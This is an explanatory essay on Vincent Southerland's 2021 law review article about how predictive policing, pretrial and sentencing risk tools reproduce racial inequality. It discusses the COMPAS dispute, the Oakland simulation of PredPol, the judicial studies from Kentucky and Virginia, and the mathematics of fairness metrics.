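# Vincent Southerland's "The Intersection of Race and Algorithmic Tools in the Criminal Legal System"

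## The tools, the reform debate and Southerland's work before 2021

*The Intersection of Race and Algorithmic Tools in the Criminal Legal System* (2021) is an article in the *Maryland Law Review* by Vincent M. Southerland, a law professor at New York University (NYU) and former public defender. It is about the software and scoring systems that American police, judges and parole boards use to try to forecast crime. Southerland argues that these tools, as currently designed and used, perpetuate the racial inequality of the criminal legal system. He thinks reformers should use them only if they design, deploy and oversee them on the premise that racism is a permanent feature of that system.

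Southerland uses the term "algorithmic tools" to include artificial intelligence, machine learning and actuarial instruments. Actuarial instruments calculate scores from statistics on past cases, much as an insurer prices a policy. Most of the tools at the centre of the debate were of this older, simpler kind. In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2019) noted that two of the best known, one for courts and one for the Chicago police, each applied a fixed equation with a limited set of factors to a static body of data.

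### How a developer builds a risk score

A developer first chooses an outcome to predict. The outcome must appear in official records, so a tool for bail or sentencing usually predicts a new arrest or charge within a set period, not crime itself. The developer then searches the records of people who previously went through the system for facts that correlate with the outcome, such as earlier convictions, age or a pending charge. The developer gives more weight to facts with stronger correlations.

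Suppose 30 percent of all the people in the records faced a new charge within two years, but the share was 45 percent among those with two or more convictions and 20 percent among those over forty. A simple tool would add points to a new defendant's total for having two or more convictions and subtract points for being over forty. Finally, the developer divides the range of totals into bands, so the official who receives the result sees a low, medium or high rating.

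The rating describes a group, so a high score means that people with similar records often had the outcome in the past, though some did not. Statistics cannot settle every step of the design. Jessica Eaglin's *Constructing Recidivism Risk* examined the many choices developers make in building these tools. For example, they must decide where to put the line between medium and high risk. A lower line labels more people who will reoffend as high risk, but also more who will not.

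COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by the company Northpointe, was the most disputed of the court tools. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica investigated it in 2016 and reported in *Machine Bias* that Northpointe derived its scores from 137 questions, some answered by the defendant and others filled in by staff from criminal records. The questions included whether a parent had ever gone to jail or prison and how many of the defendant's friends took illegal drugs. Race was not among them, but Northpointe co-founder Tim Brennan told the reporters that it was difficult to leave out items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, because the score becomes less accurate without them. A tool can therefore omit race and still sort people partly along racial lines. Defendants could not easily check how far COMPAS did this, because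 Northpointe treated its calculations as proprietary.

### From patrol to sentence

These tools can affect a person before any arrest. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where more crime will occur, and commanders send officers there. Other programs rank people. According to Huq, Chicago's Strategic Subjects List used eight data points to rank people already known to the police by their risk of being involved in a shooting. The data points did not include race or gender, but critics soon condemned the police for directing disproportionate attention to African American men.

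After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions. Pretrial risk assessment tools estimate the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested. Many of them use prior convictions and pending charges. *Broken Tools*, NYU Law's 2022 account of Southerland's article, points out that most of the tools combine both risks into one score. This is a defect because a judge might respond to the risk of a missed hearing with a reminder and to the risk of a violent crime with detention.

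Sentencing tools estimate the chance of reoffending, typically from criminal history, antisocial attitude, demographics and socioeconomic status. ProPublica reported that by 2016 judges in nine states received such scores at sentencing. The scores were meant mainly to identify candidates for probation or treatment, but one led to a longer sentence for Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man convicted of stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a plea deal, with the prosecutor recommending a year in county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. At a later hearing, Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge then cut the term by six months, to eighteen, and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS. Judges rarely quantify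 a score's effect in this way.

Officials can also use the scores later, in prison classification, parole and supervision after release. A Wisconsin corrections official called the system a "giant correctional pinball machine" when describing how staff could consult the scores at every decision point.

### Why reformers welcomed the tools

Statistical forecasting in criminal justice is older than the software, and until about the 1970s criminologists often openly used race and nationality as predictors. In the 1980s legislators turned to mandatory sentences, and some abolished parole, so officials had fewer individual decisions to make and less use for forecasts. Interest in forecasting revived as states struggled to pay for the prisons and jails they had filled.

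By the 2010s, reformers supported the tools for several reasons. Police, prosecutors and judges make decisions at every stage of a case, and their prejudices affect those decisions. A score that applied the same rule to everyone seemed a plausible check. Under money bail, a defendant who cannot pay a set sum waits for trial in jail, and the tools let judges base release on an estimate of risk instead. Reformers also hoped that if judges could identify the many people who posed little danger, they would lock up fewer of them. Southerland credits the reformers with good intentions and calls their aims "lofty and admirable".

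They could also point to Virginia, which began using a risk tool for nonviolent felonies statewide in 2002. In 2014, according to the state's sentencing commission, judges sent nearly half of the defendants they assessed to alternatives to prison. Growth in the state's prison population slowed to 5 percent after 2005, from 31 percent in the previous decade. These figures do not isolate the tool's effect from other changes in Virginia, and a later study that Southerland cites found no reduction in incarceration.

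In 2014 Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, warned that risk scores might worsen unjust disparities in the courts. He asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them, but it did not. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh had reviewed 19 risk instruments in 2013 and found that researchers had usually tested each one's validity in only one or two studies, often carried out by its developers. Desmarais could find little American research on whether the scores were racially biased.

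### The COMPAS report

To fill that gap, ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. Of the people the tool marked as likely to reoffend, 61 percent did. For violent crime, the share was 20 percent. That figure is not as bad as it sounds because, as Huq observed, violent crime is so uncommon that a tool could score well on accuracy by rating everyone low risk.

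The report became famous for finding that the kinds of errors COMPAS made differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9 percent of black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7 percent of white defendants as lower risk, against 28.0 percent of black defendants. ProPublica counted both medium and high ratings as "higher risk", so the percentages depend partly on that cut-off. After adjusting for criminal history, later offending, age and gender, the reporters still found that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to receive a higher score for future crime of any kind.

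Northpointe rejected the analysis. According to Huq, its main reply was that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both sides could be right about the numbers, because when two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, a score can indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups but have different error rates. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp studied a different tool in 2016, using the records of about 35,000 federal offenders, and concluded that the higher average scores of black offenders did not come from bias in the tool.

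The ProPublica figures establish that wrong high ratings in Broward County fell more heavily on black defendants. They cannot show how much of the recorded reoffending reflected conduct and how much reflected where the police were looking, because ProPublica counted new charges as reoffending.

### From the Bronx to NYU

Southerland first encountered these tools at pretrial hearings, as a staff attorney at the Bronx Defenders, a public defender office in New York. When a client's score was favourable, he used it to argue for release. When it was not, he suggested there were problems with the calculation. This was a sensible way to defend a client, but he told NYU Law that he did not then think deeply about the tools' wider role.

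He then spent seven years at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organisation, where he represented people sentenced to death and children serving life without parole, and led its advocacy on race and policing. In 2015 he returned to public defence in the federal courts. He said in *Change Agent*, a 2021 NYU Law profile, that across these jobs he saw clients "basically being warehoused" after schools, employers and health services had failed them. In February 2017 he became the first executive director of NYU's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law. NYU Law (2020) announced his appointment to the faculty, which took effect the following summer. He is now an associate professor, director of the Criminal Defense and Reentry Clinic and the Center's faculty director, according to NYU Law's *Faculty Director* page.

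Southerland (2018) set out his early position in an April essay for the American Civil Liberties Union. His main concern was the data that algorithmic tools learn from. In Ferguson, Missouri, where the police were by then known for racially biased enforcement, black people made up 67 percent of the population and 93 percent of arrests. A model trained on such records would reproduce the disparity as if it showed who commits crime, and would send police back to the same neighbourhoods, where new arrests would add to the same pattern in the data.

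Southerland asked officials who used the tools to confront racism directly and to make its eradication "the ultimate goal of any tool used", but he did not ask them to abandon the tools. He said tools had to account for any bias found in the data. He also wanted communities and people with experience of the system to help interpret the numbers, and courts to use the scores only within a system committed to due process, fairness and reducing incarceration. To make agencies accountable, he endorsed algorithmic impact assessments, an idea from NYU's AI Now Institute. Agencies would disclose their algorithms and open them to outside audit and public dispute. He did not say who would have to prove that a tool was fair, or what should happen to one that failed.

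Over the next year and a half, he saw how little existing remedies could do. New York City appointed him to its Automated Decision Systems Task Force, which was to recommend policies for the city's use of algorithms. He also moderated the criminal justice sessions at a June 2018 workshop for lawyers who had challenged such systems in court. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) describes one case from the workshop, in which a boy in Washington, D.C., had pleaded guilty to robbery, partly because he was promised probation. He behaved perfectly while awaiting sentencing. But after an assessment called SAVRY (Structured Assessment of Violence and Risk in Youth) rated him a high risk for violence, probation was no longer on offer.

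His lawyers looked for the research behind SAVRY and found two validation studies, one about twenty years old and the other an unpublished master's thesis. The judge excluded the assessment. The juvenile system had used SAVRY since 2004, and nobody had challenged it before.

Richardson, Schultz and Southerland (2019), in *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report*, recount that the judge limited the ruling to that one case and later rotated off the court. Other judges kept ordering the assessment over defence lawyers' objections. In New Orleans, Kentrell Hickerson received a 100-year sentence after a trial in which the central question was whether he belonged to a gang. He later learned from press reports that the police had a program mapping people's social connections. He asked for a new trial and lost, because prosecutors maintained, over his objection, that the program had played no part in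 his case. Richardson and colleagues recommended that lawyers judge their success by structural change in government agencies rather than by narrow fixes to particular systems.

### What changed in 2021

The 2021 article grounds that ambition in critical race theory, a body of legal scholarship on how law and racism shape each other. Its proponents hold that racism is an ordinary part of how American institutions work, so rules that never mention race can still preserve a racial hierarchy. Derrick Bell, one of its founders, went further and argued that racism is permanent and that gains against it are temporary. Southerland builds the article on Bell's stronger claim. He also co-edited a collection of lectures named for Bell, according to the magazine Hammer & Hope.

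In 2018 Southerland wanted every tool to aim at eradicating racism. He revised that goal in 2021, telling reformers to stop trying to "solve or eradicate" racism and instead to account for it at each stage of design, use and oversight. He also answers a question the 2018 essay had left open by requiring officials and designers to show that their tools do not perpetuate racial harm, whatever their intentions. He connects the tools to what he calls a "pragmatic abolitionist ethos", which means using reform to move money and reliance away from policing and prisons and towards education, health and welfare. He does not expect either the tools or the system to disappear soon.

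## How the article argues that the tools reproduce racial inequality

Southerland makes his case against the tools in the first of the article's three parts. He begins with the police because they both create and use crime data. Officers choose where to patrol and whom to stop, so their records reflect those choices as well as people's offences. According to NYU Law's account of the article, he also objects that arrest statistics do not show how each case ended. An arrest still counts if prosecutors drop the charges, and a community with many such arrests "appears to be dramatically more dangerous than it actually is". Such records start the feedback loop he described in 2018, in which each forecast shapes the data for the next.

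### The Oakland simulation

To support this argument, Southerland cites a simulation by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights questions. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested the published algorithm of PredPol, then one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing software, on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because people report their own drug use in public health surveys, which gave them evidence about the offence that did not come from the police.

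They first built an artificial population that matched Oakland's demographics and used a 2011 national survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was fairly uniform across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

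Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. The algorithm divides a city into small squares and gives each a baseline crime rate. Every recorded crime raises the forecast for its square, and the increase fades exponentially over time. The squares with the highest forecasts become the next day's "hotspots". In the simulation, black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same across races.

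In a second run, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers sent to a hotspot would find 20 percent more crime there, and they added the extra crimes to the data. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted squares grew over the year.

One weak point of the simulation is that people do not always take drugs where they live. A month later, in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, often in homes, and that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. Home addresses are therefore a reasonable guide to drug use, though a poorer one to dealing.

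The more serious problem is that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Its customers used it for offences such as burglary and car theft, which the police mostly learn about from victims. Lum replied that willingness to call the police also varies between neighbourhoods, so reports from the public can be skewed too. The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, cites some evidence for this, a 2012 federal report which found that black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report a crime than white and higher-income victims. But we cannot work out the size of the skew for burglary from Oakland's drug records.

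PredPol's founders had data on those offences from a field trial in Los Angeles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests in three police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes to patrol when they had time between other duties. The algorithm drew the boxes on randomly chosen days and a human analyst drew them on the others, and officers did not know which had drawn them. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but recorded crime there was also higher, and there were no more arrests per crime.

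This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests in Los Angeles more racially skewed than a human analyst did. As Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the arrests themselves were unbiased, because both methods could have inherited the same bias. They also warn that pessimism may be warranted if a department uses data on arrests or discretionary offences instead of reported crimes, which is close to what the Oakland simulation tested.

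The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts that the company had left on an unsecured server. Nobody outside the company had examined its actual forecasts on a large scale before. In 20 of the 38 places covered, most white residents lived in areas that received fewer forecasts than the median, or none. The same was true of black residents in only four places and of Latino residents in seven. These figures appeared in December 2021, too late for Southerland's article, but they are better evidence than a simulation could be for his claim about where such tools send the police. They do not show whether the forecasts were wrong, because the reporters had no independent measure of crime in each area.

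### When a feedback loop grows

An example with invented numbers shows why the strength of a feedback loop depends on how commanders use the data. Areas A and B each have 100 offences a month. The police have always sent 60 percent of their patrols to A and 40 percent to B. They record offences in proportion to their presence, so their files show 60 offences in A and 40 in B.

If commanders allocate next month's patrols in proportion to recorded offences, they again send 60 percent to A and record 60 offences there, so the original 60:40 imbalance never shrinks or grows. If they instead send every patrol to the area with more recorded crime, the next month's records show 100 offences in A and none in B, which appears to confirm their decision.

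The proportional rule keeps the split steady only because the two areas have equal crime. If A had 110 offences to B's 100, officers would record 66 and 40, the next split would be 62:38, and the gap would widen each month until A had all the patrols. When its data included only crimes that the police discovered themselves, a more elaborate model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) also ended up sending every patrol to the area with the most crime, even if the difference in crime did not justify that.

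Reports from the public weaken the loop. If each area again has 100 offences, residents report 50 of them, and officers discover a share of the other 50 equal to the area's share of patrols, the files show 80 offences in A and 70 in B. The next patrol split is about 53:47, and the one after that is 51:49. Public reports correct the split this well only because the two areas have equal true crime rates and their residents report crime equally often. In the 2017 model, adding reported crime reduced the error but did not remove it.

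PredPol flagged only the highest-scoring squares, which strengthens the feedback loop because it is close to sending every patrol to one area. But it worked mainly from crimes that the public reported, which weakens the loop. The loop also requires officers to follow the forecasts, and there is little evidence that they did. In the 11 departments that gave The Markup arrest records, arrest rates in a flagged area were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime there that day. Southerland describes a real mechanism, but nobody has shown that it was strong in the cities that bought PredPol.

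### What became of PredPol

Some cities had already rejected predictive policing software by the time the article appeared. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* recounts that the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in spring 2020 after years of local opposition. That June, Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing, and Oakland's council voted unanimously for a ban in January 2021. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica the same year.

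The software was inaccurate in at least one place. For The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), reporters checked 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, against crimes that people later reported. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below half a percent. The reporters counted a forecast as correct if the right type of crime occurred in the box at any time during a shift of more than eleven hours, which is a lenient standard for timing. Unreported crimes could have hidden some successes, though hardly enough to change the conclusion. A police captain said the department had rarely used the software, if at all, so Plainfield wasted its money, but its officers could not have created much of a feedback loop.

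Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers, took over its customers and began buying some of its intellectual property. SoundThinking said it had not bought the crime prediction code. But it had owned HunchLab, another predictive policing product, since 2018, so software that directs patrols continued after PredPol ended.

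### Pretrial scores

Police records also shape the scores that judges see at bail hearings. Route Fifty's *Criminal Justice Algorithms Still Discriminate* (2023) describes the work of the legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe, who calls police and court records "carceral knowledge sources". She objects that developers rely on these records and leave out what people who went through the system know about it.

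NYU Law reports that Southerland criticises the secrecy of pretrial tools, whose developers do not always reveal which factors they use or how much weight each one carries. Without the weights, a defence lawyer cannot tell the judge how much of a client's score comes from, say, an old arrest in a heavily policed neighbourhood. He also criticises the use of a single score for two different risks. Better design could fix this, since some tools already report the two risks separately.

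Publishing the weights would not remove the influence of race. Yang and Dobbie, in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, studied pretrial data from New York City and found that nearly all commonly used algorithms disadvantaged black people through factors that correlate with race. They proposed statistical corrections that would have reduced the number of black defendants detained. Their results support Southerland's account of the data but also suggest that developers can reduce the harm without abandoning prediction.

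Judges still have to decide what to do with the score, and in Kentucky their biased use of it made matters worse. The state had introduced a pretrial tool to reform bail. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), which summarises the research, reports that judges rejected the tool's advice to be lenient more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities in release grew, and the tool did not ultimately increase the number of people released. The harm came when judges departed from the recommendations, so it would have occurred even with unbiased data. Comparing judges' responses cannot show whether the data were also biased.

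Interviews help to explain why judges follow some scores and not others. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Esthappan (2024) spoke to 27 judges in four large urban courts. Many doubted the scores but used them when short of time. One said that if he had not read the file before a hearing, he could look at the number and move on. Another admitted citing a low score to justify a release the victim opposed.

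The judges also overrode scores in both directions. One routinely dismissed high scores that she thought came from a long record of minor offenses, and gave the example of a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine. Several judges feared news coverage of a released defendant who went on to hurt someone, but detaining someone harmless brought no comparable scandal. Esthappan concludes that this imbalance pushes judges to use the scores mainly to justify harsher decisions.

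Some judges Esthappan interviewed worried that outdated convictions, unemployment or a lack of schooling acted as stand-ins for race and poverty, which is Southerland's complaint about the data. Esthappan's main finding is about how judges use the tools, and it relies on their own accounts. He did not measure whether they treated black and white defendants differently, so the study offers a plausible explanation for results like Kentucky's but does not confirm them.

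### Sentencing scores

Southerland objects to sentencing tools partly because he thinks they are unfair to the individual. Of the four kinds of factor that the tools typically use, only criminal history is mainly a record of what the person has done. He calls this "digital profiling" because the tools prescribe how to treat people according to the group they resemble. The law professor Sonja Starr makes a similar criticism in the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *Starr critical of risk assessment scores for sentencing*, where she says that "every mark of poverty serves as a risk factor".

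A Pennsylvania tool, for example, gives a defendant under 21 five points for age, on a scale that runs to 18, and gives someone over 49 none. Two people with the same record and the same offence can therefore get different ratings because of their ages. As a defender of the tools could point out, judges also generalise from age and background, only less openly. But a judge can hear why a particular 20-year-old is unlike the others, whereas the tool adds the same five points for every defendant under 21.

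The best evidence on what happens when courts adopt such a tool comes from Virginia. Southerland relied on an early account of this research, which the economists Stevenson and Doleac have since published in final form as *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). They found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. They again detected no fall in incarceration and no gain in public safety. The departures tended to be towards harsher sentences. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, judges in the study rejected 57 percent of recommendations to divert a defendant from prison, but only 27 percent of recommendations against diversion.

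Pruss also reports that Virginia judges sentenced black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, which is biased use of the tool. But the tool would have lengthened sentences for young people if judges had followed it strictly, and their departures from it limited that harm. The problem with age came from a difference in aims rather than bad data, since young people do reoffend more often. The tool scored youth as a danger, while judges often treated it as a reason for mercy.

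The Virginia results do not show whether the scores overstated the risk that black defendants posed. If they did, black defendants faced that error in addition to the harsher sentences at each score. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) tried to separate the sources of bias using the COMPAS records that ProPublica had published. They found racial bias in the data, and common statistical models trained on the data made it worse, so cleaner records might not be enough. Their test could not examine COMPAS's proprietary formula, and it depends on their assumption that no good evidence shows black people committing crimes at a significantly higher rate.

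After public criticism, Pennsylvania's sentencing commission changed the outcome its tool predicted from rearrest to reconviction, so that dropped charges no longer counted as reoffending. This answers one of Southerland's objections, though a conviction still usually begins with a police decision to arrest someone. But Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, and the commission's own analysis found that it had no effect on sentencing.

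### Reform aimed at the accused

Southerland argues that tools which forecast defendants' behaviour direct reform towards "changing the behavior of those being consumed by the system", and leave the system's own operation unchanged. He calls the results "retail reforms where wholesale change is needed". This argument is his broadest, and it would apply even if developers had perfect data and judges followed every score.

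A pretrial tool, for example, estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, but it does not identify whether the reason would be homelessness, drug use or something a court could easily fix. HRDAG's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* quotes a public defender who complained that the tools "just tally risk factors". A judge in Esthappan's study wanted to impose lighter conditions more often, but her county had no mental health clinic and nowhere for homeless people to go, which a more accurate score would not have changed.

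Southerland goes too far when he says that the tools ensure "all reform efforts" will focus on the accused. Legislators adopted many pretrial tools to change what judges did, by replacing money bail and reducing detention. Forecasts about places can also lead to responses other than policing. In Newark, New Jersey, analysts found that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots, and a housing organisation used the data to decide where to build affordable homes, according to The Markup. Southerland himself proposes applying the tools to officials. His claim is better understood as a criticism of what most agencies have chosen to predict than as a claim about prediction in general.

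Defenders of the tools usually reply to critics that the alternative is a police officer or judge relying on instinct. The law professor Sandra Mayson makes a version of this argument in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019). She argues that any prediction uses the past to guess the future, so in a racially unequal society both human and algorithmic predictions will carry that inequality forward. On this view, abandoning the tools would not solve the problem. The law professor Peter Salib goes further in *Abolition by Algorithm* and proposes using algorithms to reduce both imprisonment and serious crime.

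Mayson is right that a biased tool could still be better than a more biased judge, and a court deciding whether to buy a tool should compare it with human judgment. But the tools have not done well where researchers have made that comparison. In Los Angeles, the racial make-up of arrests was about the same with the algorithm as with a human analyst. Virginia's tool did not reduce racial disparities, according to the study Southerland cites, and in Kentucky they grew. Results from three places cannot show how every tool performs, and the Virginia and Kentucky results came from judges and scores together. Still, the combined result is the one that matters to a defendant, because courts buy these tools for judges to use.

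The comparison also does not refute Southerland's structural claim, because a judge without a score still tries to predict the defendant's behaviour and has the same few options. Mayson does not think returning to human judgment would solve this, and argues that reducing racial disparity in prediction will require more fundamental changes in how the criminal justice system understands and responds to risk.

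## What the article proposes, and the difficulties

In the second part of the article, Southerland recommends that reformers accept racism as permanent and design their reforms accordingly. He would require officials and designers to show that their tools do not perpetuate racial harm. He would also use the tools to examine system actors, and give people's own stories more weight than numbers about them.

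### Designing for permanent racism

The premise that racism is permanent comes from Derrick Bell, who wrote in *Racial Realism* (1992) that racial equality is "not a realistic goal" and that black Americans who kept aiming for it faced "frustration and despair". He borrowed his method from the Legal Realists, early twentieth-century scholars who argued that judges choose between competing premises according to their own values and then present the result as logic. Bell thought racism often guided that choice. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a medical school's practice of reserving places for minority applicants. Bell objected that the Court had applied equality as an abstract rule and ignored why so few black students reached medical school. A risk score that omits race is open to a similar objection.

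Southerland also quotes Bell's book *Faces at the Bottom of the Well*, which says that even successful efforts produce only temporary "peaks of progress", because "racial patterns adapt in ways that maintain white dominance". Higgins reviewed it in *Derrick Bell's Radical Realism* soon after the book came out.

The obvious objection is that this is fatalistic, because reformers seem to have little reason to try if no gain lasts. Bell replied that accepting the permanence of racism frees people from despair and lets them look for strategies that might work. The law professor Leroy Clark challenged the premise itself in *A Critique of Professor Derrick A. Bell's Thesis*. He used the historical record to dispute Bell's claim that discrimination had not truly diminished, though he allowed that some would call this a dispute about whether a glass is half empty or half full.

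Southerland gives a practical answer to the charge of fatalism. He hopes for "more peaks of progress during our lifetimes than valleys of despair", and thinks reformers will get them only if they plan for racism instead of expecting to solve it. Most of his proposals do not need a premise as strong as Bell's, that racism is permanent. A court will use a bail tool for perhaps ten years, and Clark could agree that racism will affect arrests throughout that time. Permanence matters mainly because it means officials can never stop checking the tools.

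One way to follow this recommendation is to adjust the data for unequal policing. Suppose surveys show that people in two neighbourhoods use drugs at the same rate, but the police make three arrests in the first for every one in the second. A developer could count each arrest in the first neighbourhood as a third of an arrest. This correction is possible because the surveys measure drug use independently of the police, as they did in the Oakland simulation. For most crimes, developers have no comparable independent measure. Victim reports are one possible substitute, but according to Just Tech's *Predictive Policing Is Still Racist*, training a tool on them does not seem to make it less biased.

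Such corrections also carry a legal risk. Designers usually need to take race into account to make them, and *Race-Aware Algorithms* reports that some scholars worry courts will treat this as intentional discrimination. Yang and Dobbie's proposal for New York's pretrial tools could face that challenge because it uses race as an input, according to Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of "Race Blind" Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom*. Courts could therefore allow a tool with unintended unequal effects but forbid a deliberate attempt to correct them.

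Southerland's other practical idea is to treat a forecast "hot spot" as a public health problem. According to NYU Law, he suggests that such places could attract support and investment instead of more policing. This would make mistakes less harmful, because a quiet street is better off with an unneeded youth centre than with unneeded patrols. It would also weaken the feedback loop, since youth workers do not make arrests. But if the forecasts still came from police records, the money could go to places that were heavily policed in the past and miss places with greater need. A city council would also have to find the money.

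### Who has to prove harm

Under the US Constitution, a person who complains of racial discrimination by the state generally has to prove that officials intended it. The leading criminal case is *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). A Georgia jury had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a black man, to death for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases in the state. After adjusting for dozens of other factors, the researchers found that defendants charged with killing white victims were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing black victims. The Supreme Court assumed the study was valid but upheld the sentence by five votes to four, because McCleskey had not proved that anyone in his case acted with a discriminatory purpose.

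A defendant has an even harder time challenging a risk score, because the formula probably leaves out race, its designers probably meant well, and the vendor may refuse to disclose the weights. Southerland says current law "insulates these tools from review or intervention". He would put the burden on the officials and designers, and judge a tool by its effects, regardless of what they intended.

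American civil rights law already addresses unequal effects through the doctrine of disparate impact. Bains explains in *When Machines Discriminate* that, under this doctrine, a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group is unlawful unless it serves a substantial and important interest and no less discriminatory design is available. Southerland's rule appears to be more demanding, because disparate impact law would let a court keep a tool with unequal effects if it had a good enough reason and no less discriminatory option. The person challenging the tool would also normally have to prove the unequal effects first.

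The federal government has since moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". In December, the Justice Department repealed the disparate impact parts of its Title VI regulations without taking public comment. Title VI is the civil rights law that covers organisations receiving federal money, including many police departments and courts. A second order that month told agencies to argue that existing federal law overrides state laws regulating AI. Bains, whose report comes from a civil rights coalition, calls the legal theories behind that order far-fetched.

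Bains stresses that disparate impact remains the law and looks to states and private plaintiffs to enforce it. This approach is more promising for jobs and housing than for policing. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue under the Title VI disparate impact regulations, so enforcement depended on federal agencies. Now that the Justice Department's rules are gone, a defendant who objects to a biased score can no longer rely on the most relevant of those agencies to enforce them. States and cities could still adopt Southerland's rule for their own agencies.

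He also proposes algorithmic impact assessments, which he had endorsed in his 2018 essay. Before adopting a tool, a police department or court would study its likely effects on different groups, publish the results and let the public respond. The proposal is modeled on the environmental impact assessments that American agencies carry out before building a road or a dam. A well-known weakness of that model is that the federal environmental statute requires an agency to study the damage a project will do, but not to choose the least damaging option. An agency could similarly report that a tool is biased and still buy it.

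The agency would also have a reason to be lenient with a tool it already wanted. An assessment before purchase could not show how judges would respond to the scores, which was where the trouble arose in Kentucky. Southerland later acknowledged in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance* that public review can also give a harmful tool "a patina of legitimacy", because officials can answer residents' complaints by saying that the tool has already passed. He still thought transparency was worth having. An assessment would be stronger if a failing result barred the agency from using the tool, but then the law would have to define failure.

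### What counts as racial harm

Any such definition faces a mathematical problem, which also lay behind the COMPAS dispute. For example, a tool might rate two groups of 1,000 people each, and the police might later rearrest 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Later rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged as high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged and later rearrested | 300 | 180 |
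| Share of flagged people later rearrested | 60% | 60% |
| Share of rearrested people whom the tool flagged | 60% | 60% |
| Wrongly flagged, among people not rearrested | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The vendor can correctly say that flagged people are rearrested at the same rate in both groups, and that the tool flags the same share of those who go on to be rearrested. A defence lawyer can also correctly reply that people in the first group who would not have been rearrested are more than twice as likely to be flagged as similar people in the second.

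The gap follows from the different rates of rearrest. Let *p* be the share of a group that the police later rearrest, *v* the share of flags that prove correct, and *c* the share of rearrested people whom the tool catches. Then:

Wrong-flag rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *c*

With *v* and *c* both at 0.6, the last two terms multiply to 0.4 in each group. The first term is 1 when half the group is rearrested and about 0.43 when 30 percent is, so the wrong-flag rates are 40 and 17 percent. If both groups have the same *v* and *c* but different *p*, the rates must differ unless the tool makes no wrong flags. Leaving out factors linked to poverty may not reduce the disparity much. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) cites research on the COMPAS data in which even a model that used only age had a similar disparity in errors.

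A legislature could choose to equalise the errors by adopting equalized odds, a standard that *Reprogramming Fairness* proposes for sentencing tools. It requires both the wrong-flag rate and the share of reoffenders caught to match across groups. Suppose a better tool reached a 17 percent wrong-flag rate in the first group while still catching 300 reoffenders. It would wrongly flag about 86 people. In that group, 78 percent of its flags would then be correct, against 60 percent in the second, so a judge could no longer read a flag the same way for everyone.

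Equal wrong-flag rates alone would be a poor test, because an agency could meet it by flagging more people in the second group until the tool wrongly flagged 280 of them instead of 120. That would remove the disparity, but another 160 people who posed no danger could lose their liberty.

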